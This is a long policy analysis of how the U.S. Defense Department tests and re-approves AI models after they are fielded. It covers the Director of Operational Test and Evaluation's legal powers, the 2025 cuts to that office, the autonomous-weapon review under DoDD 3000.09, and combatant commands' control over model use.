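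Limits on contractors have a similar weakness. A Department of Defense rule lets a contractor's employees take part in a test only to the extent that they would support the system in real missions. This keeps most of a missile maker's engineers away from the test, because few of them would support the missile in combat. But the company that makes the detector supports it every day by monitoring and retraining it. Its engineers might legitimately take part in much of the test, and excluding them could make the test less realistic. Testers have to make sure that the engineers don't give the model more attention during the test than it would get afterwards. Test plans for AI must state whether anyone trains the model during a test event, which is a useful safeguard.

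The contractor limit also applies to operational tests, but the agencies now take more of their data from the contractor's own tests. For those data, a less prominent rule matters more. The agency must independently verify, validate and accredit any automated test tool that supplies data for an operational evaluation. So if the company writes the program that scores each new version of the detector, the agency can't accept the scores without checking the program.

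Before collecting data in integrated tests, the agencies must also set up a formal process for deciding which data are good enough to use. The process must include a review of previously accepted data that later hardware or software changes may have affected. For the detector, the agency would have to ask whether results from version 6 still apply to version 7. This is one of the few places where the instruction directly addresses old evidence about a changed system, but it sets no standard for how much a system must change before the old results no longer apply.

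For programs on the oversight list, the Director's staff provide another check by analyzing the data themselves. That check weakened when the 2025 reorganization cut the office's authorized civilian positions from 126 to 30, according to Senator Warren's office (2026), citing GAO.

### Staff, tools and access to models

An agency can have every formal protection and still depend on the developer because it doesn't know how to test the product. Speaking about a new command-and-control system that the Army plans to start deploying in fiscal year 2027, Nelson said that "evaluating AI is tough" and that ATEC had never evaluated a true data layer, the shared store of information on which such a system runs. Nelson also warned against asking a language model how it reached an answer, since the reply may just confirm the biases of the user and the model. According to AFCEA, Nelson then invited industry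 to suggest better methods. That's sensible because companies employ many of the people who know how to test AI, but using their suggestions would leave the Army judging companies' products partly by methods that companies had proposed.

Researchers working for the Director's office have tried to give testers methods of their own. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024) reports on work by seven research organizations, which produced 71 publications and other products. The work included a "test hub" for assessing AI consistently, new ways to score models, and a tool for choosing test sets that cover a given range of conditions. For the detector, such a tool could show testers that almost none of their 500 vehicles appeared at dusk.

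Handling the data has been a more basic problem. *ATEC's Digital Transformation*, from the U.S. Army, describes tests of a laser pointer-tracker on an aircraft that produced thousands of infrared frames, more than ATEC's tools could process. Staff shipped hard drives across the country, analysts waited weeks for the data, and months passed between a test and a decision. Testers could not keep up with monthly updates under those conditions. ATEC has since built a cloud-based data-sharing network authorized to run at both unclassified and classified levels. In an October 2023 demonstration, analysts using ATEC's digital infrastructure produced results within 60 seconds of collecting the data, according to Gaydon and Barrett.

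Better software for testers doesn't necessarily help them test AI. The U.S. Army's *Solving The Wrong Problem*, by a team from ATEC's internal AI competition, argues that the command already has the AI tools it needs and should use them to build a common data environment. That could save evaluators a lot of time finding and comparing results, but they would still need a way to tell whether a model's answers were right. In January 2026, GAO made three recommendations about how the Navy tests its ships, including one on investing in digital test infrastructure. The Navy fully agreed with only one of the three.

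Testers' access to the model depends heavily on the contract. The program manager must make sure testers can get the relevant trained models and developer datasets, and the rights to use them. If the contract covers only the first version of the detector, the agency may have to negotiate for version 2 with a company that has already been paid and has little reason to help. The contract should therefore cover every later version too, and testers need to see it before the manager signs it.

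## What can the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation do about a system already in use?

The Director can study how a fielded system performs, criticize it to the Secretary and Congress, and refuse to approve a weak plan for testing it. But the Director cannot take the system out of use and has no clear legal power to order a new test. The office has the most power over the decision to start full production, and most fielded systems are already past that point. Much of the Director's work on later versions rests on Pentagon instructions, which a Secretary can change without asking Congress. The office also has far fewer people than it had in early 2025.

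### What the law gives the Director

Section 139 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, gives the office its general powers. The Director monitors and reviews all operational testing in the department, including tests of small programs. The military departments must promptly report the results of every operational test they run to the Director. The Director may also send observers to any of these tests and see any department records the Director considers necessary.

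These rights still apply after fielding. If the Director's staff heard that the vehicle detector was missing trucks in one theater, they could ask the combatant command for its labelled images and calculate the detector's recall themselves. But the right of access covers records and data "in the Department of Defense," so it probably wouldn't extend to logs that only the company held.

The Director may report a finding directly to the Secretary or Deputy Secretary without anyone's approval, and the law makes the office independent of acquisition officials. The Director must answer requests from Congress for information about operational testing and send an annual report to Congress and department leaders by January 31.

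The annual report is slow for a system that changes every month. If the detector failed in October 2025, at the start of fiscal year 2026, the report covering that failure would be due by January 31, 2027. By then the company would have updated the detector about 15 times. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) is dated March 2026, after that year's January 31 deadline.

If the annual report is classified or otherwise restricted, the Director must also give Congress an unrestricted version. The department had removed all the unclassified annual reports from the Director's website by July 31, 2026, according to Senator Warren's office. Warren and other lawmakers argue that Congress meant the public to have these reports. The law doesn't expressly require the department to post them, but the Director can't stop the use of a system and so depends on other people to read the findings and act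 on them.

Section 4171 of the U.S. Code, *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, also gives the Director stronger powers over major programs. Nobody may run an operational test of such a program until the Director has approved the plan and its funding in writing. The Director's report on the test must reach Congress exactly as the Secretary received it, though the Secretary may attach comments.

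The Director may bring any of the department's acquisition programs under these rules, whatever its cost, by designating it a major program for this purpose. This matters for AI because a model can affect which targets a command strikes and still cost much less than a ship.

The same section bars a company that helped develop a system from taking part in setting the criteria for data collection, performance assessment or evaluation in its operational test. So the detector's maker couldn't help decide how much recall was enough in a follow-on operational test. It is less clear whether the ban covers the routine monthly checks that determine whether such a test is held.

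### What the law leaves out

Neither section gives the Director any power to stop units from using a system. Neither mentions drift, software updates or follow-on operational testing.

Section 4171 requires the Director to report "as soon as practicable" after the department decides to use a system before the final production decision. The report may therefore arrive when units already depend on the system, and the law doesn't require anyone to act on the Director's opinion.

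The Director's power to approve test plans is also weaker after fielding. A program can't hold its initial test without an approved plan, and it can't go into full production without that test, so the manager has a strong reason to fix the plan. If the Director rejected a follow-on test of the detector as too small, the test couldn't go ahead, but both commands could keep using the detector. A manager who never wanted the test would lose very little.

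Congress has written a rule for changed systems in one area, live-fire testing, in which testers fire munitions at a combat vehicle, or fire a weapon at realistic targets, to measure the damage. Section 4172 of the U.S. Code also requires these tests for an upgrade that the Secretary considers likely to significantly affect a vehicle's survivability or a missile's lethality. New AI software that chose where a missile hit its target might qualify. But the Secretary decides which upgrades count and can waive the test on the grounds that it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical. The rule works by holding up production, and a software update sent to missiles already in storage may not involve any production.

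The F-35 fighter illustrates the gap. In March 2024 the department approved full-rate production, the one decision that has to wait for the Director's report. That July, the program office resumed accepting new jets after a halt of about a year. Their upgraded computers ran interim software good enough for training but not yet for combat. Neither section 139 nor section 4171 required the program office to wait for an operational test of that software. The Director still reports on the aircraft, with its own chapter in the fiscal 2025 report, but can no longer use the production decision as leverage.

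### Which duties rest only on policy

Instruction 5000.98, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), sets out the duties that deal most directly with changed models, including the trigger criteria and the "more dynamic" follow-on testing for AI. The Director's own office wrote it.

| Power or duty | Source | Value once a system is in use |
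| --- | --- | --- |
| See department records and test data | Law | Staff can check performance themselves |
| Send observers to operational tests | Law | Useful only if someone holds a test |
| Approve operational test plans | Law, for major and designated programs | Can improve or block a test, but not force one |
| Report before full-rate production | Law | None after the production decision |
| Advise the Secretary and inform Congress | Law | Can persuade others to act |
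| Trigger criteria for new evaluations | Instruction | Can lead to a test, but the program manager writes them |
| Follow-on operational testing | Instruction | The main way to test a changed system |
| Reports to support fielding decisions | Instruction | Give the decision authority a second opinion |
| Stop use | Neither | None |

Some of the duties in the instruction limit what testers and program offices can do. For programs on the oversight list, testers need the Director's agreement to change an approved plan. A test also counts as incomplete if required data are missing, unless the Director waives the requirement. If the plan for the detector called for 800 labelled vehicles and a command supplied 200, the program office couldn't declare the test finished without a waiver.

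The law allows the Director to write testing policy, but only "by authority of the Secretary of Defense." The Director could draft a rule requiring an operational test after every major change to a model, but the Secretary could refuse to issue it. A Pentagon board can also waive rules that have no basis in statute.

There is a good argument for keeping technical details such as test methods out of the law. The department's AI manual dates from 2024 and still excludes generative AI, and Congress might take longer than the department to correct a similar gap in a statute. The argument is weaker for the basic duty to re-evaluate a changed system, because that duty shouldn't need revising each time the technology changes.

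### How a program joins or leaves the oversight list

The oversight list also comes from the instruction, although it builds on the Director's legal power to designate programs. It includes every program that meets the statutory definition of a major defense acquisition program. The Director can add others on three grounds:

- **Cost:** the program exceeds the dollar threshold for a major program, or could do so.
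- **Interest:** Congress or the department takes a strong interest in it. This can include a critical program on the rapid middle-tier pathway.
- **Mission:** the system provides or enables a critical combat capability, or is a "militarily significant change to an existing system."

Under the third ground, a change to a fielded system could bring it onto the list. If the detector had only counted traffic and a new version began to nominate targets, the Director could reasonably treat that as a militarily significant change.

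Before adding a program, the Director must formally notify the relevant parts of the department, and service officials supply the program's acquisition strategy and any test concepts. The instruction has no matching procedure for removal, and does not require the Director to give notice or reasons, or to check whether the system is still changing. In August 2026, Senator Warren's office published a letter in which lawmakers asked the Secretary what criteria the department uses to add and remove programs, who decides, and how often. They also asked whether the services or defense companies had helped choose the programs removed in 2025.

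A program that meets the statutory definition of a major program keeps its legal protections whether or not it is on the list. An AI program listed only because the Director designated it would lose much more if it were removed. In the detector's case, the Director would lose a seat on its test team and the power to approve its test plan, and nobody outside the service would have a duty to analyze the results and report on them to Congress.

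The detector's trigger criteria would still apply, and the service test agency could still test the detector. The Director would also keep the legal right to see the data, but probably wouldn't have anyone assigned to look at them.

One accepted reason for removing a program from the list is that it has completed its testing. This makes sense for a missile that won't change much, but less sense for a model that is updated every month. That is a good reason to keep AI programs on the list longer, which the Director's office has said it may do.

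### Why the Secretary cut the office

On May 27, 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the Director's office to shrink to 30 civilian posts and 15 assigned military personnel. The order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), also ended the office's contractor support within seven days. The office could ask for contractors again after 60 days, subject to review by the Deputy Secretary. Hegseth appointed Carroll Quade, a Navy testing official, to perform the Director's duties.

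Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year and, DefenseScoop reported, to ensure "that warfighters get what they need faster."

Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate its non-statutory functions, which include much of its work on changed AI models. The department didn't cancel the policy instruction that assigns this work, so the duties formally remain, but an office that has to choose what to drop will probably protect the work that the law requires.

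In November 2025, Hegseth gave a broader reason for accepting less oversight: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) quotes the remark from a speech about acquisition reforms. The idea is that troops may be in more danger without a new system than with an imperfect one. This is a serious argument for AI in particular, since a detector held six months for approval may fail to recognize vehicles the enemy has since disguised. The services also have their own test agencies, so a second analysis in the Pentagon can look like duplication.

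Critics dispute that the second analysis is duplication. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked how it could be efficient to "gut the office responsible for testing our equipment," according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). A service test agency reports to the service that bought the system, and a second analysis is most useful when that service would not welcome the findings. Warren and other lawmakers also complained that, as of May 2026, the department had given them no analysis to justify the cuts.

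### What the 2026 audit found

GAO published its audit of the reorganization on June 30, 2026. Its table of authorized civilian posts shows a steep cut followed by a partial recovery:

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
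| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

Other accounts of the same audit, including the lawmakers' letter, give 126 civilian posts before the cut. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) adds that 106 of them were filled. The 126 may include civilian employees of the military departments whom Hegseth's order sent back to those departments. The total in GAO's table is the safer starting point because it is counted on the same basis as the later figures.

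The list of programs shrank too, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for the previous four years. The staff cuts weren't the only cause. Some programs had finished testing, and the department had canceled or merged others, according to Military Times. The Director's office decided that still others no longer needed oversight. Those decisions are the hardest to interpret, because an office with fewer people has a reason to decide that fewer programs need oversight.

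POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from a watchdog group that opposed the cuts, counts only the programs overseen for operational testing, which fell from 251 on the May 2025 list to 152 on the July list. The programs that lost this oversight included the Army's Next Generation Squad Weapon and its new standard-issue rifle. Congress created the office partly because of the failures of an earlier Army rifle, the M16, in Vietnam.

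The remaining staff have more to do, even though the list of programs is shorter. The office had about three listed programs for each civilian post before the cuts (265 ÷ 89) and nearly four by January 2026 (173 ÷ 45). These ratios understate the increase in workload because they leave out the contractors who used to help. The office's action officers, who assess individual programs, told GAO that they had received more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They warned that weapons might reach troops with undocumented shortfalls.

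This evidence is limited because the action officers had watched colleagues lose their jobs, and GAO identified a risk but did not confirm any case in which a fielded weapon had an undetected problem. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes. However, a smaller office is less likely to find problems in fielded weapons, so the lack of confirmed cases a year later isn't very reassuring.

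The audit also showed that a legal right to data is of little use without a practical way to get them. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center, managed the office's test data under contract. When that work stopped, the staff had trouble getting the data for about two months. In that time, the company could release two new versions of the detector. The office also lost some of its secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified programs.

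Two other changes affect how well the office can deal with AI. It closed the directorate that handled policy and emerging technologies, Military Times reported, although it added staff for cyber and space. It also lost its senior civilian deputies, who ranked roughly with two-star generals. Lower-ranking action officers took on the deputies' jobs in addition to their own. The director's main power is persuasion, so the office needs people the services will listen to. A mid-level civilian may find it harder than a senior deputy would to tell a general that a popular system has stopped working.

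Fast-moving programs get the least attention. In February 2026 the oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, even though Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. Action officers told GAO that the services could use the middle-tier pathway to avoid some testing requirements. A new AI system could easily start on that pathway, and the office would not oversee it until the Director designated it.

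### What the office plans to do about AI

In the introduction to the fiscal 2025 report, Quade describes AI mainly as something the department's testers must prepare for. Quade lists it with hypersonic weapons, directed energy and other technologies that are changing faster than test facilities, and calls for "significant and sustained investments" in those facilities. The facilities would have to test American systems and imitate enemy systems that use AI.

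Quade's most useful proposal for fielded models is to work with industry to build in software diagnostics that reveal problems early. DOT&E also intends to use data from a system's whole life, including maintenance and the first operational use of new software. The detector's software, for example, could record each box an analyst rejects and send the record to testers. This would let them track the detector's precision, though not its recall, without running a separate test.

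Quade also wants testers to measure the workload, fatigue and frustration of people who use AI, and notes that surveys are often the only way to do so. Surveys could reveal that tired analysts had stopped checking the detector's boxes, a problem that would not show up in its recall.

These are plans, and the office has fewer people to carry them out. It also intends to "reexamine and overhaul" testing policy and manuals with other parts of the department. The overhaul could fix gaps in the rules for changed models, such as the lack of a deadline for retesting. It could also remove some existing duties, since few of them are required by law.

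### How Congress has responded

Congress amended section 139 in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. The Secretary must now request enough money for the Director to carry out the office's legal duties. The Director may hire federally funded research centers to help plan tests and analyze data, and the Secretary must ensure there is money for this. The Director also gained an explicit right to see the services' approved test plans and review them independently.

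The same act gave the Director a new duty to ensure that operational testing supports the objectives of the defense acquisition system. The office remains legally independent of acquisition officials, but the new wording could help a program manager argue that a retest shouldn't delay a release. The amendments don't give the Director power over systems already in use or set a minimum number of staff.

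In a statement accompanying the 2026 appropriations act, Congress also directed the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganization had affected its testing work. Military Times reported that the office had not submitted the report by May 2026. GAO made no formal recommendations, but it suggested that lawmakers consider whether to explicitly require oversight of middle-tier and classified programs. It also asked whether the Director has enough authority over staffing and leadership posts, and whether the department needs its own store of test data.

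The U.S. Congress may settle some of this in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2027. Section 212 of the House version deals with the deputy director posts that the reorganization downgraded, and section 211 of the Senate version concerns an alternative pathway for testing. Neither provision will have legal force unless it is included in the final act.

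## Does an autonomous weapon need fresh approval after an update?

Under Pentagon rules, an autonomous weapon needs fresh approval only if an update takes it outside what senior officials approved before. Any update needs some testing, but routine monthly retraining of the weapon's model probably doesn't need a new approval. Software that only suggests targets to people doesn't need this approval at all. The rules don't specify who decides when a change is large enough to need approval, so the service that owns the weapon makes the first judgment. President Trump ordered a revision of these rules by early September 2026, but no revised text appears to be public as of early December.

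### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, sets the rules. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further ..." The definition includes weapons that an operator can watch and stop. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but the set of all tanks of a certain model is not.

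Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on the operator's role, not on how advanced the technology is (Congressional Research Service, 2026). An update could therefore make a weapon's model much more capable without changing its category. A small software change could make a semi-autonomous weapon autonomous if it removed the operator's choice of target.

The vehicle detector only draws boxes for an analyst. Suppose the company puts the same model in a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives on it. An operator launches it over farmland, and it attacks any tank the model recognizes. The munition is autonomous because the operator chose an area and a type of target but not a particular tank or formation.

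### Who approves one

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first review, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the second. The second group must verify that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, that lawyers have reviewed it, and that someone is monitoring for changes in its environment, data inputs and use, which would include drift.

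Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review:

- **Semi-autonomous weapons** that have no autonomous mode.
- **Supervised defenses for people:** weapons that protect bases or crewed vehicles and ships from sudden or massed attacks, under an operator's supervision. They may select only objects as targets, such as incoming missiles.
- **Supervised defenses for drones:** weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, with the same limits on supervision and targets.
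- **Non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons** used against objects, such as a jammer.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need" if any of the four reviewing officials asks. The waiver doesn't cover the directive's separate testing requirements. *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, part of the fiscal 2026 defense act, requires the Secretary to tell the congressional defense committees about a waiver within 30 days. The notice must include the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and an estimate of how long the waiver will last.

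Little public evidence shows how the review works in practice. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Asked again in 2023, the department declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

### What testing an update needs

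The directive requires "appropriate" testing of every change made to an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon after initial operational testing, to ensure that the change has not degraded critical safety features. This is regression testing, although the directive doesn't use the term, and a weapon can pass it without having improved.

Suppose the munition must break off its attack if it leaves its assigned area. After each update, testers could rerun the same simulated flights and check that it still does. If it breaks off correctly in all of *n* independent runs, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is roughly:

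3 ÷ *n*

After 100 test runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 such runs, which is one reason the department wants testers to use simulation and other automated tools whenever feasible. Simulated runs help only if the simulation resembles the real battlefield.

Testers must also look for new behavior, which the directive describes in terms of operating states. The munition's states might include searching, tracking and attacking, and a "state transition matrix" shows how it can move between them. If an update adds or revises a state, testers must examine how the weapon behaves in that state. If an update changes the matrix, for example by letting the munition abandon one tank and search for another, the whole system may need follow-on operational testing.

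This scheme suits conventional software better than machine learning. Retraining the model could change which vehicles the munition attacks without adding a state or changing the matrix. The update would still need regression testing, but it might not get the fuller testing that a change in targeting would justify.

The extra testing of states and transitions happens "as directed by" the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. This is the closest the Director comes to a power to order a retest. It applies whether or not the weapon is on the oversight list, but it rests only on policy. The Director may also have less money to use it, since the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

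### When an update needs a new senior review

The threshold for a new senior review is higher. The weapon's algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures must "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon, and the difference must put the weapon "outside the scope of what was previously approved." A new algorithm by itself therefore does not trigger a new senior review.

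The Department of Defense doesn't define "substantially," but the likely results for the munition are:

| Change | New senior review? |
| --- | --- |
| The company retrains the model on more images of the same tanks | Probably not |
| The company replaces the model with a different type that does the same job | Unclear |
| The munition starts attacking trucks as well as tanks | Probably, unless the earlier approval covered trucks |
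| Units move it from farmland to a city | Probably, unless the earlier approval covered cities |
| The enemy starts using decoys that nobody expected | Possibly, even without an update |

Whether an update needs fresh approval depends largely on how the reviewers describe what they are approving. They could approve a range of later versions in advance, such as any retrained model that attacks the same targets in the same terrain and passes a fixed set of tests. This would work much like the trigger criteria for ordinary retesting. The directive allows it, because a weapon covered by an earlier approval doesn't need another review. But the directive doesn't require reviewers to be this specific, and a vague approval could cover almost any update.

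The rule does guard against gradual change by requiring officials to compare the updated weapon with the one that reviewers approved, which may be many versions old. Suppose each monthly version of the model gives a different answer from the previous version on 2% of test images. Each change looks minor, but after 12 updates the model could differ from the approved version on as many as 24% of the images. To notice this, somebody has to keep the approved version and test new versions against it.

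The process is also awkward for software. An update that crosses the threshold needs one review before formal development and another before fielding, although a monthly update may have no separate development phase. Before the weapon was first fielded, reviewers had to verify that engineers could reprogram it quickly to correct unintended behavior. But a correction that substantially changed the algorithm might have to wait for two senior reviews while units kept using the faulty version, which would give officials a good reason to call the correction minor.

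### Who judges that a change is large enough

The military services, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies must submit any weapon that needs approval. Someone in the service that owns the weapon must therefore first decide whether an update needs approval, and the directive doesn't specify who. Senior reviewers can't rule on an update that nobody submits. A working group that includes representatives of the Director and the AI office can advise on whether an update needs approval, but only when the weapon's owner asks. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy official, told reporters that the group would gather information while senior reviewers still made "the call" on approval, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

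A decision not to send an update for senior review may leave little trace. Under the directive, acquisition guidance must require officials to document a finding that a weapon is exempt from that review, but there is no such requirement for a finding that an update to an approved weapon isn't substantial. Congress must be told about a waiver, but not about a decision that no review was needed. A service that wanted to avoid review would therefore attract less attention by calling the update minor than by asking for a waiver.

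Other people could still object to an update. The services must have lawyers review modifications to these weapons, and combatant commanders must use each weapon in ways consistent with its approval. A commander also can't modify an exempt weapon to operate outside its exemption without specific approval.

The services may not always apply the rules strictly to themselves. Pentagon officials acknowledge that weapons and other projects with AI don't always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026), which covers an October 2026 GAO audit. This is only indirect evidence, since following AI guidelines is not the same as submitting a weapon for senior review.

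### What about software that picks targets but doesn't fire?

The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it probably doesn't cover the original vehicle detector. If officials treated the detector as part of a weapon system, it would be semi-autonomous, because that category includes weapon systems that cue potential targets to operators. It would then need the testing that the directive requires after updates. It wouldn't need a senior review in either case, even if a command used its boxes to choose what to bomb.

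That result depends on an operator deciding which targets to attack, but the categories don't depend on how carefully the operator decides. Central Command used Claude in Maven to produce roughly 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. This doesn't show that anyone rushed, since many people can review targets at once. But at that rate, an update that changed the software's suggestions could affect many strikes before anyone noticed a problem. A House subcommittee has taken up software used for target development and "engagement recommendation," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

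*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues for a broader definition. It says the Pentagon should treat the AI-enabled kill chain, the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as a weapon system in its own right. Its main argument is that the existing definition already depends on what a system does, so it shouldn't matter whether the targeting decision happens inside a drone or in software that commands hundreds of them. Bondar and Mande expect that such software will soon work without a human operator.

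If the Pentagon accepted this, a major update to the commanding software could need a senior review even if none of the drones had changed. That makes sense because one faulty update could misdirect every drone. CSIS doesn't discuss re-approval, though. Bondar and Mande also want software that can quickly integrate any drone the military approves. Under the current rule, each substantial change to the algorithms or targets could raise the question of another review.

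The scope of their proposal is also unclear. Their formal definition still covers only agents that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, which would exclude the vehicle detector. But they also write that the directive would cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill," which might include the detector.

In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026), Tan prefers narrower changes. Tan wants the Pentagon to clarify what a "specific target group" is and where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps fit into the categories. In Tan's example, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation it spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one.

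The answer would decide whether some updates need a review. Suppose a software update gave an exempt, semi-autonomous swarm the ability to search for scattered tanks. The swarm would remain exempt if the scattered tanks still counted as the group the operator selected. Otherwise, the update would make it autonomous, and it would need its first senior review. Tan's changes would probably leave target-suggesting software outside the review as long as people chose the targets, but the changes would give officials a clearer standard for software agents that did more than suggest targets.

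Tan's approach looks easier to apply, although CSIS is right that software commanding many weapons can matter more than the software in any one of them. Neither proposal would settle how much a system has to change before it needs another review. If the Pentagon adopted the broader definition, it would need a way to approve a range of updates in advance, because three senior officials would probably be unable to review every monthly release.

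### The overdue revision

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive. The Pentagon may have issued a revision without releasing it, but no public text shows whether or how review after fielding has changed. Meanwhile, the department is pressing ahead with a planned Autonomous Warfare Command, for which an internal memo has set near-term deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

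Trump also ordered yearly reviews of the directive, but these don't require anyone to look again at a weapon that officials have already approved.

The memorandum could support either looser or stricter rules for updates. Trump told agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment," and a Secretary might count repeat senior reviews among them. But Trump also called for rigorous testing and barred suppliers from materially modifying systems without the government's approval. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) says the revision could radically change American policy on AI-enabled warfare.

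Senator Ruben Gallego questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis of the risks to American troops, and in a June letter he asked Secretary Hegseth how the new version of the directive would prevent friendly fire by autonomous weapons (Gallego, 2026). A defense official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator has always been "in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The 2023 text doesn't require that, and the senior review exists largely to decide whether to allow weapons that can attack without further human input.

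Congress could limit how far the Pentagon can change its review process. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill that would put the existing process into law, as Liang reported. The bill would also require systems to record how they selected targets, and would create a repository of failures and near misses. Those records could help officials judge whether an updated weapon still behaves like the approved one. The House committee's version would direct the Pentagon to update the directive but leave it more discretion. If Congress adopted the Senate approach, a Secretary could no longer drop the senior review by rewriting the directive, but the unclear threshold for when an update needs review would also become law unless Congress defined it.

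## What do combatant commands decide about the models they use?

A combatant command decides whether, where and for what purposes its staff use a fielded model, and how carefully people check its output. It usually doesn't choose which version it gets, set the program's budget, or make the formal findings on whether the model is fit for use. Commands still judge their models all the time, because they run exercises with new versions and see failures first. They are good at judging whether a tool helps them, but much worse at judging how often it is wrong.

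### What a commander controls

Title 10 gives a combatant commander authority over military operations in the command, including how to employ its forces. One commander might let analysts use the vehicle detector to count traffic but forbid them to start a strike request from one of its detections. Another might allow strike requests only over farmland and only after a second analyst has confirmed the vehicle from a separate source. Either could order analysts to switch the detector off when it snows.

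The choices a command makes about a model can matter as much as the model's accuracy. If one in five of the boxes a model draws is around an empty patch of field, the errors are a nuisance when the model is used to count traffic but dangerous when it is used for a strike.

Commanders can restrict a model quickly because they don't have to wait for a test report. But a restriction covers only the commander's own forces. If one command stops using a detector in snow, another could continue to use it in those conditions. Formally withdrawing a system involves other officials.

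### What a commander usually lacks

A service or defense agency normally buys the model, and its program manager controls the configuration, budget and test planning. A commander who dislikes a new version can complain or stop using it, but usually can't make the program manager restore the previous one or pay for a new test.

The Department of Defense formally counts combatant commands among the components whose heads must plan, fund and report on operational tests. But the heads must do this through acquisition executives, program managers and a designated test organization, and when a service supplies the system, all of these work for the service.

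Some newer tools give users more control over the model itself. Users of the Maven Smart System can choose which algorithms process their data, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how an Army corps developed the system. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes imagery for the military, has a tool, GAMBLER, for creating new models in the field. Training a model for a unit's particular needs now takes hours or days instead of months, according to a speech by the agency's director, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (Whitworth, 2025). A unit that retrained the detector this way would be using a version that the program manager might never have seen and that the program's test plan might not cover.

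### How exercises count as tests

Combatant commands contribute to formal evaluation mainly through exercises. The Department of Defense lists these exercises as one source of operational test data and tells test agencies to use exercises as much as they can. The initial operational test must cover whatever the exercises left out.

An exercise has one big advantage over combat as a test because the organizers know the right answers. If the organizers park 40 vehicles on a range and the detector finds 34, its recall is 0.85 and testers can look up the six it missed. But practice vehicles may be easier to find than an enemy's. Organizers also design exercises mainly to train people, so testers may not get the snow or the patterned netting they need.

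The department applies the duty to fill the gaps only to the initial test and live-fire testing. An exercise might be the only realistic test that version 7 of the detector gets.

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps used exercises this way to develop the Maven Smart System. The corps is not a combatant command, but its methods spread to Central Command when the corps's commander, General Michael Kurilla, took over there. In a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, troops practiced finding, choosing and striking targets, first in simulations and eventually with live fire. Developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises.

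Probasco describes these exercises as operational tests within the development cycle. They were realistic but not clearly independent, because the organization Probasco credits with continuous testing, the MORSE Corporation, is a contractor rather than a service test agency. Company engineers also worked beside the troops during exercises and deployments, teaching them the system and collecting complaints. That helped the companies improve the software quickly, but it makes it harder to know how well a unit would have done without the engineers' help.

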